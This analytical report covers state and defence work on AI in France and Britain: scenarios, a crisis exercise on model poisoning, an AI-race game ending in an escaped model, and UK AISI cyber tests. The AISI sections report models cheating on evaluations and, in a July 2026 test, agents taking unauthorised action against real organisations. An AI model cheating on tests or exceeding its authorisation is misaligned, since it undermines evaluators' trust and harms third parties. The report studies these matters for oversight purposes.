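Most of this evidence comes from RAND, which does such research for governments and so has some interest in finding that they need more. Its researchers are probably right that strategic effects are poorly understood. But the claim that AGI crowds out other subjects no longer accurately describes what defence ministries do.

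### Why a scenario is not a forecast

A scenario describes one way events could go. Its author need not think it likely, whereas a forecast gives the probability of an event. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), which looks ahead to 2055, contains five scenarios for the future world order. The ministry says the scenarios help planners test their assumptions, because planners otherwise tend to assume a future that fits their preconceptions. It also says the findings are not official policy.

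Readers can easily miss these caveats. When the 456-page document came out, UK Defence Journal (2024) opened its report with the scenario in which Russia wins the war in Ukraine and China leads a new world order. The journal explained that this was one of several possibilities, but a hurried reader could have thought that the ministry expected it.

Five scenarios can overlap, and the real future may resemble none of them, so it is wrong to give each a 20 per cent chance. Adding detail also makes a scenario more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that the whole scenario comes true is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11 per cent.

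Scenarios are useful for finding decisions that work in several futures. In July 2026 Britain's Government Office for Science published five for AI in 2030, ranging from slow progress to a take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A ten-year contract with one AI supplier, for example, might save a defence ministry money if progress is slow but leave the armed forces stuck with an obsolete model if it is fast. Officials can see that the right to leave the contract early is worth paying for without knowing how fast AI will progress.

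Other foresight documents describe trends. NATO's science organisation released *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* in April 2025 as advice, not as the alliance's official position. AI features prominently in the report, and one of its six trends is the "Race for AI and Quantum Superiority". The report predicts that states will compete hard for skilled people and argues that like-minded countries must pool expertise to win. It also cites experts who doubt that traditional channels for crisis communication can cope with the risks as AI spreads.

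A chart in the document shows how respondents rated each trend's impact on NATO, from 0 to 10, and when they expected it to mature. These ratings are opinions rather than measurements. The trend's title also assumes that a race exists. In *The Great AI Game*, the Austrian institute oiip argues that only the United States and China are in a contest where coming first is what counts. Other states can get AI that is good enough without building frontier models, at least while open models keep catching up within months. Denmark or Estonia would then mainly have to decide whom to depend on, and on what terms.

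### ANSSI's exercise at the Paris summit

The French cyber agency ANSSI ran a crisis exercise on 11 February 2025, the second day of the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), about 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, as did 70 companies. An annex gives 250 participants, perhaps because it counts the 50 facilitators and observers.

The organisers mixed AI specialists, security experts, crisis managers and people from industry in each crisis room. They then revealed a prepared story in two parts:

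- Opportunistic criminals exploit a critical flaw in an open-source model built for office work, and data leaks out through a company's AI assistant.
- Attackers working for a state poison video surveillance data at an airport to compromise a critical AI control system. Poisoning means corrupting the data an AI system relies on, for example so that it no longer notices a certain type of bag.

AI is the target in both parts, whereas the British cyber assessments mainly treat it as the attacker's tool. Eleven questions guided the discussion, including what would alert participants to an attack on their AI, how they would choose a safe supplier, and what they would do first in a crisis.

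The most useful answers in ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* concern repairs. A software company can usually fix a flaw by sending its customers a patch, but retraining a model is expensive, and an updated model may not work with the changes customers have made to their own copies. It can also be hard to identify the word or phrase that triggers the fault. Participants suggested filters that block dangerous inputs, a temporary replacement model, or small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

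They also agreed that a victim should disconnect a compromised machine from the internet but leave it on to preserve evidence. They recommended manual procedures for critical tasks in case the AI fails, limits on automatic decisions, and security alerts that data scientists can understand. They noted that buyers still lacked standard security criteria for comparing models.

These are sensible lessons from people who know the field, but the exercise was a discussion. Nobody attacked a working system or measured how fast the teams responded, so it can't show how well French companies would cope. ANSSI had also based the scenario on its own earlier risk analysis, so participants were unlikely to uncover a danger it had not already considered.

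ANSSI held the exercise because it thought AI experts and security experts did not cooperate enough, and participants then named the separation between the two research communities as a major obstacle. They may well be right, but the difficulty of repairing models is a more informative finding because it does not repeat the organisers' starting view. ANSSI published the scenario and instructions in English, so other organisations can run the exercise and see whether they reach the same conclusions.

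### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build very powerful AI. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, not a state, began developing it in 2017. On its page *Intelligence Rising*, CSER, the Cambridge centre involved, describes the game as a training workshop. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games. Its list of client groups includes students, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, but has no category for governments.

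The game usually takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), and goes as follows:

1. Players form teams, usually the United States, China and two technology companies.
2. In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions. These can be almost anything, such as a treaty or a cyber attack, but the limit forces players to decide what deserves their attention.
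3. The team also divides its research effort across a "technology tree", a chart of which advances in AI make others possible.
4. All teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep some moves secret even afterwards.
5. The facilitator decides what happens, using each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and describes the new state of the world.
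6. The tree leads to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The facilitator also judges how safe an advanced system is.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China. Ross Gruetzemacher, the facilitator, told the players that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The teams kept racing, and by 2027 in the game, human-level AI was within reach. None of them spent anything on safety research that turn. One team eventually released a model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

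The players chose to block the chips and neglect safety, but the greater risk of invasion, the speed of progress and the deadliness of the model came from the rules and the facilitator. As TIME points out, the designers built the game on their belief that extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous.

The chance of catastrophe written into a game's rules can greatly change how often the game ends in disaster. Suppose, as an invented example, that teams ignore safety for five turns. If the rules set the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent per turn, 83 per cent of games end in disaster. If they set it at 2 per cent, only about 10 per cent do. The players behave identically in both versions, so the number of disasters is not evidence of the real danger.

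Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they accept that they pushed its stories in particular directions. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and for the rest they relied mostly on memory and some client reports.

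In the games, teams that played companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally, and teams usually split into American and Chinese blocs. These patterns probably owe more to the players than to the technology tree, though the tree may better explain why rivals often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Researchers could separate the two influences by giving similar groups different rules and comparing the results, but the 43 games all used largely the same rules.

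Some governments run such exercises themselves. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that American officials began planning for AGI in 2022 and played out Chinese and American moves against each other. The details are classified, so outsiders can't check what assumptions those officials made.

Gruetzemacher wants players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". The game may do that well, but it gives British or French officials less practice with the decisions they would face themselves. The usual teams include no middle power, so no player has to decide what to do when an ally controls access to the best models.

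## State testing of AI models

In a test, scientists give a real model a task and record what happens, whereas in a crisis exercise the organisers decide what the AI can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published enough about its tests, especially those on cyber attacks, for outsiders to see how a state body tests models and judge how far to trust the results.

### A civil institute with security partners

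AISI, a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says the institute's purpose is to keep the country from being "caught off guard" by progress in AI, and that its scope covers both safety and security.

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. He said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, because security had been part of the institute's work from the start and it has continued to study civil subjects.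 It had originally planned to measure how AI affects individuals and society, and since the change it has studied whether chatbots misinform voters and whether AI makes office workers more productive.

AISI's closest security partner is the NCSC, part of GCHQ, which helps it design cyber tests. When the government renamed AISI, it also promised that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. MI5's new AI centre draws on AISI's expertise. Jade Leung, who is helping the defence ministry set up its advisory group, is also AISI's chief technology officer, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

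AISI's position between the civil and secret parts of government has advantages. AISI argued in October 2024 that state-backed testers can draw on national security expertise that others lack. For example, intelligence officers may know which step of a project has stopped a criminal group. A tester who also knows this can check whether a model helps with that step, which a university researcher would not know to do. As a civil body, AISI can also publish, hire academics and work openly with companies. Its results reach the top of government quickly. The Prime Minister saw the findings of its hardest cyber test before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

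The same closeness creates a problem of trust. Evidence that a model can break into networks could interest both GCHQ's defenders and its intelligence collectors, and outsiders can't see which of them receives it.

### Getting access to a model

AISI picks systems to test that are likely to match or surpass the best available. It then needs the developer's consent, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

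A member of the public who asks a leading model to attack a network will usually encounter classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. AISI can have these filters switched off because it is a "trusted testing partner", a status it explains in its *Incident Report* (2026). Its results therefore show what a model can do, rather than what an ordinary customer can get it to do. They are most relevant to someone who steals a model or gets around the filters.

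Privileged access also has limits. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, days before its launch. Four days leave little time to try different tools or instructions, which might have improved the model's results. AISI also left two earlier OpenAI models out of part of a study of model behaviour because it lacked full access to the written reasoning they produced as they worked.

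### Tasks and scoring

AISI uses two main types of cyber test. In the first, called capture-the-flag, the model has to exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to find a hidden string of characters, the "flag". Most of these tasks test one skill at a time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

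A real attack requires using many skills in the right order, so AISI also builds cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Each attempt has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The budget affects the results because models were still making progress when they reached it. AISI runs several attempts per model because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. It counts both the steps completed and the attempts that reach the end. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

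A model can sometimes get a flag or complete a step by breaking the rules, so these scores are less objective than they look. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. Asking the models about it didn't help much, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff therefore read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and they know of no case where cheating has inflated a published result. They concede that this check may get harder as models improve.

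The tests can also go wrong. In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with open internet access and with classifiers off. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The serious attempts failed and AISI found no resulting harm, but it stopped its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and resumed most of its work, with support from the NCSC, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). However, a model tested without the internet may do worse than it would for a criminal, who can look things up online, and its score is hard to compare with earlier ones.

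### What ten attempts can show

In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to establish that Mythos Preview had become twice as good in a month, or that it was now twice as good as GPT-5.5.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain such a score is. Statisticians calculate a 95 per cent interval with a method that captures the true success rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole experiment. The Wilson method suits small samples. If *p* is the share of successes, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, the limits of the interval are:

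(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 of 10, this gives (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11 to 60 per cent. For 6 of 10, it gives (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or about 31 to 83 per cent. The table applies the same method to AISI's other published results on its ranges, including some from the later tests described below.

| Model | Published | Range | Attempts finished | 95% interval |
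|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
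| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap between 31 and 60 per cent, so a true success rate of 45 per cent, for instance, is compatible with both scores. Overlap doesn't prove that two models are equally good, and testing the difference directly is better. The improvement from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, because if two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37 per cent of the time.

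The newer Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a range that imitates industrial systems, which the April version had never done. This is other evidence that the newer version was better. To tell whether it was better from The Last Ones alone, AISI would need many more attempts. With 100 attempts per version and the same success rates, the intervals would be 22 to 40 per cent and 50 to 69 per cent, and would no longer overlap.

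These intervals cover only chance variation between attempts, not the difference between a simulated network and a real one. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task shows a system can do at least that much, but failing doesn't show the task is beyond it, since a bigger budget or better tools might have made the difference. When Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower in April, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

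### How fast do cyber time horizons double?

AISI also measures time horizons on a set of narrow cyber tasks, at a success rate of 80 per cent. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which is growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which is a factor of about 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) leaves open whether they began a faster trend or were a single jump.

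AISI's estimate nearly halved in three months, so it deserves caution. AISI fits its curve to only a few models, though the February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The tests can't measure ability beyond their hardest tasks, so the upper end of the newest models' horizons is very uncertain.

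The result also depends on AISI's choice to limit models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on its ranges. Without this limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the result understates what an attacker with more money could achieve.

Independent data support roughly this speed. Results from METR, an American non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, imply that those horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The "four months" in the British defence leaders' letter is therefore close to the evidence for software and cyber tasks. AISI does not calculate time horizons from its ranges, so the results it published in December 2026 don't provide a new doubling time.

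### Zero Energy

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC helped to review its defences. Unlike the designers of The Last Ones, the designers of Zero Energy deliberately built in no route to success.

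On 1 December AISI announced that two models had solved the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The small number of attempts matters much less here, because even if Sol had made only five attempts, the confidence interval for its success rate would be 0 to 43 per cent, far below those of the Astra models.

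The median successful run also became faster and cheaper, falling from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A criminal group could afford dozens of attempts at that price, but it would first need a model with its safeguards disabled, as they were in AISI's test.

The conditions favoured the models in other ways. A faulty router let them start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without passwords. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, and AISI had turned off one of the standard Windows defences for technical reasons. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services. The result is good evidence that these models can move through a protected network on their own, but poor evidence that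 they can get in from outside or evade people looking for them. If Sol started from the same position, the comparison between the three models is still fair. AISI plans to test starting positions outside and inside the network.

The failed prediction shows that AI progress can surprise even the people who build these tests, who have seen more of the models than almost anyone outside the companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April. The NCSC called the result a significant step up but said it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

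### What AISI publishes and withholds

AISI has tested many more models than it has reported on in detail. At one stage it had published two detailed evaluations but tested 22 models whose names it withheld, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. All 22 were vulnerable to attempts to get around their safeguards. AISI later pooled results from more than 30 systems in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Pooled results show how fast the technology is moving, but a company can't use them to choose the safest model.

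AISI became more open about cyber results in 2026, when it published named models' scores within weeks of testing them. It has good reasons to withhold other material. A detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals, and a developer might train its next model on published tasks, on purpose or by accident, which would make the scores meaningless. Companies might also refuse access if AISI revealed their trade secrets. But outsiders can't tell whether AISI left out a particular result for one of these reasons, or because it was embarrassing or uninteresting.

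### France and the international network

France placed its equivalent, INESIA, closer to the defence establishment. The institute dates from January 2025. The Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN) steers it with the economy ministry's directorate for business. INESIA joins four existing bodies and has no legal form of its own. Its members are the cyber agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a group of data experts who help the state regulate digital platforms.

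For a state tester, an agreement with the developer matters more than being close to the Prime Minister. France's arrangement has an advantage on paper, since a finding about a model doesn't have to pass from a science ministry to the security agencies. But ANSSI still had no access to Mythos in April 2026, the month AISI published its results on Mythos Preview.

Institutes can share some of what they learn. Nine countries, including Britain, France, Japan and the United States, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with the European Union in November 2024. By February 2026 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like AISI, it dropped "safety" from its name, but its new name describes methods rather than using the word "security". Governments can agree on how to count successful attempts in a test even if they disagree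 about how dangerous AI is or how to regulate it.

Institutes need common methods to compare their results. If one allows a model 2.5 million tokens and another allows 100 million, their scores can't be compared. In 2025, members of the network jointly tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats, and in July 2026 they met in Seoul to work on best practice. Britain has also made separate agreements with Australia and Germany. Common methods don't give every member the same access to models, however, so a smaller institute may know how to run a test but have no model to test.

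### Public tests and classified benchmarks

American officials test models both openly and in secret. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

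The two institutes had a political interest in the result, as Estonia's intelligence service did when it tested DeepSeek. But other researchers can check part of their work. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark with 41 tasks on software flaws, where it scored 32 per cent. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model within days. Other researchers could then repeat the ExploitBench test, but not the one on AISI's private range.

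The American Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 asked developers for early access to their best models. According to The Cipher Brief, it also directs the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to test models in classified settings and determine when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model".

Secrecy allows better tests in some respects. Officials can use unpublished security flaws, copy the networks of real power stations and compare a model with the tools of a foreign intelligence service. They can also keep developers from training models on the tasks. But outsiders cannot check the tests' sample size, budget or threshold.

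Suppose, as an invented example, that a model counts as "covered" if it finishes a range in at least 5 of 10 attempts. The May version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 times, would be covered and the April version, which finished 3 times, would not, although the data are too limited to distinguish the two reliably. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would be covered in about half of such tests. If the test were secret rather than public, officials could point this out but outside statisticians could not.

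### What researchers gain and lose

State testers give researchers tools as well as findings. AISI made Inspect, its software for running tests on models, freely available in 2024. It has since released Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did in a long run, and optstop, which ends a test once further attempts would add little. A university group can use these to run better experiments without spending months building software.

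State tests also provide an independent check on companies. A developer has commercial reasons to call its model powerful and legal reasons to call it safe. AISI's results gave banks, ministries and foreign agencies evidence about Mythos Preview that did not come from Anthropic. AISI depends on the companies for access, which could make it reluctant to publish unwelcome results. However, AISI named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its report on the July incident and admitted its own mistakes, which is evidence against that concern.

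But researchers elsewhere can rarely repeat the most important tests. A doctoral student who gives GPT-6.2 Astra a cyber task will use the public version, with its safeguards on, and may see only refusals. If the student reports that the model is weak at cyber attacks and AISI reports that it is strong, both may be describing their results correctly. When a government laboratory withholds its results, a university team may also spend a year on a question that the laboratory has already answered.

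Open models reduce this inequality, but with a delay. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, researchers who rely on open models are studying systems whose horizons are roughly a third to a half as long as those of the models AISI can test.

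## Defence money, jobs and joint laboratories

Researchers can work closely with a defence ministry or an intelligence agency by accepting its money, joining its staff or sharing a laboratory with it. French and British researchers now have all three options. It is hard to tell whether these arrangements give a country more AI research or mostly move the same people to military subjects, because governments announce funding but rarely report what the recipients would have done without it.

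### AMIAD and its academic partners

France's defence AI agency, AMIAD, had more than 100 staff at the start of 2025 and aimed to have 300 by the end of 2026. According to the Ministère des Armées' *L'IA enjeux de défense*, 250 of them would work at its technical site in Bruz, near Rennes, and 50 at its research site in Palaiseau, near Paris, so only one post in six would be for research. The 300 is a target, so it doesn't show how many people AMIAD has hired.

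The research site is on the campus of École polytechnique, an engineering school with military status. Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, opened it on 4 March 2025 and promised €15 million for a defence institute there, where engineers and scientists from both sides would work together. The Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025) says the site is meant to develop defence AI with universities and civilian companies, attract young talent, and raise the ministry's profile by contributing to leading international publications. Publishing probably also helps attract young talent, since a young scientist who can't publish will struggle to get an academic job later.

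AMIAD began its research with doctoral theses under academic supervisors. The subjects in AMIAD's July 2024 slides, *Défense et IA*, include coordinated influence campaigns, machines that learn to explore, and the traces that reveal a faked image. All three also have civilian uses. Newspapers, for example, need to spot faked photographs. AMIAD has since set up joint projects with the research organisations CNRS and Inria, the atomic energy commission CEA and the aerospace laboratory ONERA. Some of its staff are also associate researchers in academic laboratories.

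On 18 February 2026 AMIAD and the engineering school ENSTA agreed to create a joint robotics laboratory, LARIAD. Its scientists will first work on coordinating robots that walk, roll and fly, so that a mixed group can carry out a reconnaissance or rescue mission over rough ground. They will also study voice and gesture commands and the reliability of robots' decisions. According to ENSTA's *LARIAD, laboratory of the future for defense robotics*, AMIAD will get to use the school's robots and a planned outdoor drone arena, which should be one of the largest in Europe, and ENSTA will get to work with AMIAD's AI specialists.

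The roboticist David Filliat seems to have moved from ENSTA to AMIAD, although he may have kept a post at both. AMIAD's 2024 slides list him as a thesis supervisor at ENSTA. By February 2026 he was AMIAD's research director and helped to run LARIAD. Because of the joint laboratory, ENSTA's students can still learn from him, which they might not have been able to do if he had joined a closed military site.

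AMIAD also works with Mistral, a French company that builds large language models. In March 2025 the two signed a memorandum on research into robotics, automation, models that handle images as well as text, and models that run on board a vehicle or weapon. They signed a three-year framework agreement in December. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the agreement gives the armed forces, and public bodies such as CEA and ONERA, access to Mistral's models and related software. The agreement, whose value is undisclosed, is mostly a purchase. It may save engineers at ONERA a lot of time, but it isn't evidence that Mistral's own scientists have changed what they study.

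The defence innovation agency, AID, reaches many more laboratories. It supported 187 new research projects with academic laboratories in 2025, according to Theatrum Belli's *Ouverture*, a summary of the agency's annual report. Not all of these projects are about AI, and the summary doesn't give the number that are. AID's interests range from quantum sensors to a material for mending broken bones, and the three young scientists who won thesis prizes at its forum that year worked on electromagnetism, optics and materials.

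The figure of 187 academic projects also needs some caution because the same summary mentions only 12 applications from academia. AID committed €1.173 billion in 2025. About 12 per cent, €138.5 million, was for research and for finding useful inventions outside the ministry, while nuclear deterrence received €305.4 million.

### Pressure on the Alan Turing Institute

France built a new agency for defence AI, while British ministers tried to redirect an existing civilian body, the Alan Turing Institute, towards defence. The institute opened in 2015 as the national centre for data science and added AI in 2017. It was known for work on health, the environment and, more recently, responsible AI. It depends heavily on public money, including a £100 million grant in 2024.

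In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chairman, Douglas Gurr. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025) reports that he wanted the institute to "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities". Its other work would have to be "reoriented" to support this. Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* reports that Kyle also suggested overhauling the leadership and made future government funding depend on "delivery of the vision" in his letter. The institute is legally independent, but it can't easily refuse the government's request because it relies on government funding.

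The institute replied on 15 August that it would do more on defence and national security, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). It also promised to continue work on health and the environment where this served the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced on 4 September that she would leave, and Kyle lost his post in a reshuffle the same month. By late October the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit its new direction, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025).

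Kyle's letter probably did not end all 78 civilian projects, although Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* comes close to saying that it did. A press report reposted in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change* shows that, before the letter, the institute already planned to shut or offload almost a quarter of its 101 projects (about 25) and to concentrate on defence, the environment and health. Some of the 78 projects had simply finished.

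Ministers gave a different explanation. Lord Vallance told Parliament in September 2025 that the institute was narrowing its work after an official review in 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). He had an obvious reason to play down a colleague's pressure, but the earlier plans partly support his account. UnHerd (2025) went further and blamed the institute itself, which researchers and former staff had criticised for having little effect on British AI. Most likely, the institute was going to shrink anyway, and Kyle's letter, which put one of the institute's own three priorities far above the others, changed which subjects survived.

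The pressure continued after Kyle left his post. In 2026 UKRI, which distributes most of the British government's civil research money, published the results of another review. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praises the institute's science but calls its value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommends a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that reviewers saw "positive progress" by 30 November.

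Job advertisements show the new direction more directly than letters and reviews do. In the summer of 2026 The Alan Turing Institute (2026) advertised a permanent post, at £66,482 to £77,761 a year, in a new research centre that studies how to use AI in defence. It was also hiring for an Offensive Security Unit in its defence and national security team. Two advertisements can't show how the whole staff has changed, but they do show that the institute is acting on its promise to do defence research.

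The institute still has civilian work. Its October 2025 programme kept a health mission that builds on a National Health Service trial of digital twins, computer models that imitate a real system. The institute's new head, George Williamson, names defence, health, critical infrastructure and British businesses as areas where the country needs its own AI, according to KultureGeek's *IA souveraine*. He also mentions weather forecasting and farming. These are statements of intent, and how the institute divides its spending over the next few years will be better evidence of its priorities.

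### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The British government also pays for research in partnership with its intelligence agencies. It announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research at a NATO conference on 25 November 2024, with £8.2 million from the Integrated Security Fund (LASR, 2024). A minister told the conference that Britain had to stay ahead in a "new AI arms race".

The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* lists GCHQ, the NCSC, two government departments, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast and the company Plexal as partners in the laboratory. Its researchers study risks to AI, such as someone secretly corrupting the data behind a bank's fraud detector, and risks from AI, such as someone using a model to break into the bank. The Turing's Offensive Security Unit is part of the laboratory.

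GCHQ's involvement may let academics hear about attacks that the public doesn't know of, and may give the intelligence agency some influence over which weaknesses researchers look for. The announcements can't show how strong either effect is.

*Government signposts all-new Laboratory for AI Security Research* calls the funding "catalytic". The government pays first and hopes that companies will add their own money. A more useful measure of whether this works than the £8.2 million itself would be how much companies have contributed that they wouldn't otherwise have spent on the subject. The sum is small for public research funding. In 2026–27 UKRI plans to spend £3,653 million, about 445 times as much, on research that scientists choose out of curiosity.

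Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a civilian funder, together pay for doctoral training, research hubs in AI and quantum technology, and computing. To choose projects, they held a week-long meeting where 60 academics, government scientists and people with defence problems to solve discussed how AI could support decisions in national security. Two projects won funding.

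Richard Walters of the Turing leads one of them, a two-year project worth £1.25 million. Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research* says that he and his colleagues want to help intelligence analysts decide which data to read first and which new data would be most useful to collect. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 messages and time to read 200. The analyst has to defend the conclusions, so a program that ranks the messages must show why those 200 came first. Hospitals and fraud investigators face much the same problem, so the methods could be used outside defence too. Five institutions share the money, an average of £125,000 each per year, which is enough for a small team.

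### Added or displaced?

New defence money can increase the total amount of research, or it can change the subject of research that would have happened anyway. Under its standard terms for doctoral theses in France, for example, AID can pay a fixed sum that covers the whole thesis, or half that sum. If it pays half, the host institution finds the rest from its own resources or another funder.

Say that a thesis costs €120,000, that AID has €1.2 million to spend, and that the universities have €1.2 million of their own. These figures are invented. Four outcomes are possible:

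| What happens | Defence theses | Other theses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID spends nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| AID pays for whole theses | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| AID pays half, and universities use their own money for the rest | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| AID pays half, and universities find new money for the rest | 20 | 10 | 30 |

In both the third and fourth rows, AID can truthfully announce that it has helped to start 20 theses and doubled the effect of its money. This is a real gain only in the fourth row. In the third, the total number of theses is no higher than if AID had paid for ten in full, and the ten theses on other subjects are gone. An outsider who sees only the number of theses AID supports can't tell which case applies.

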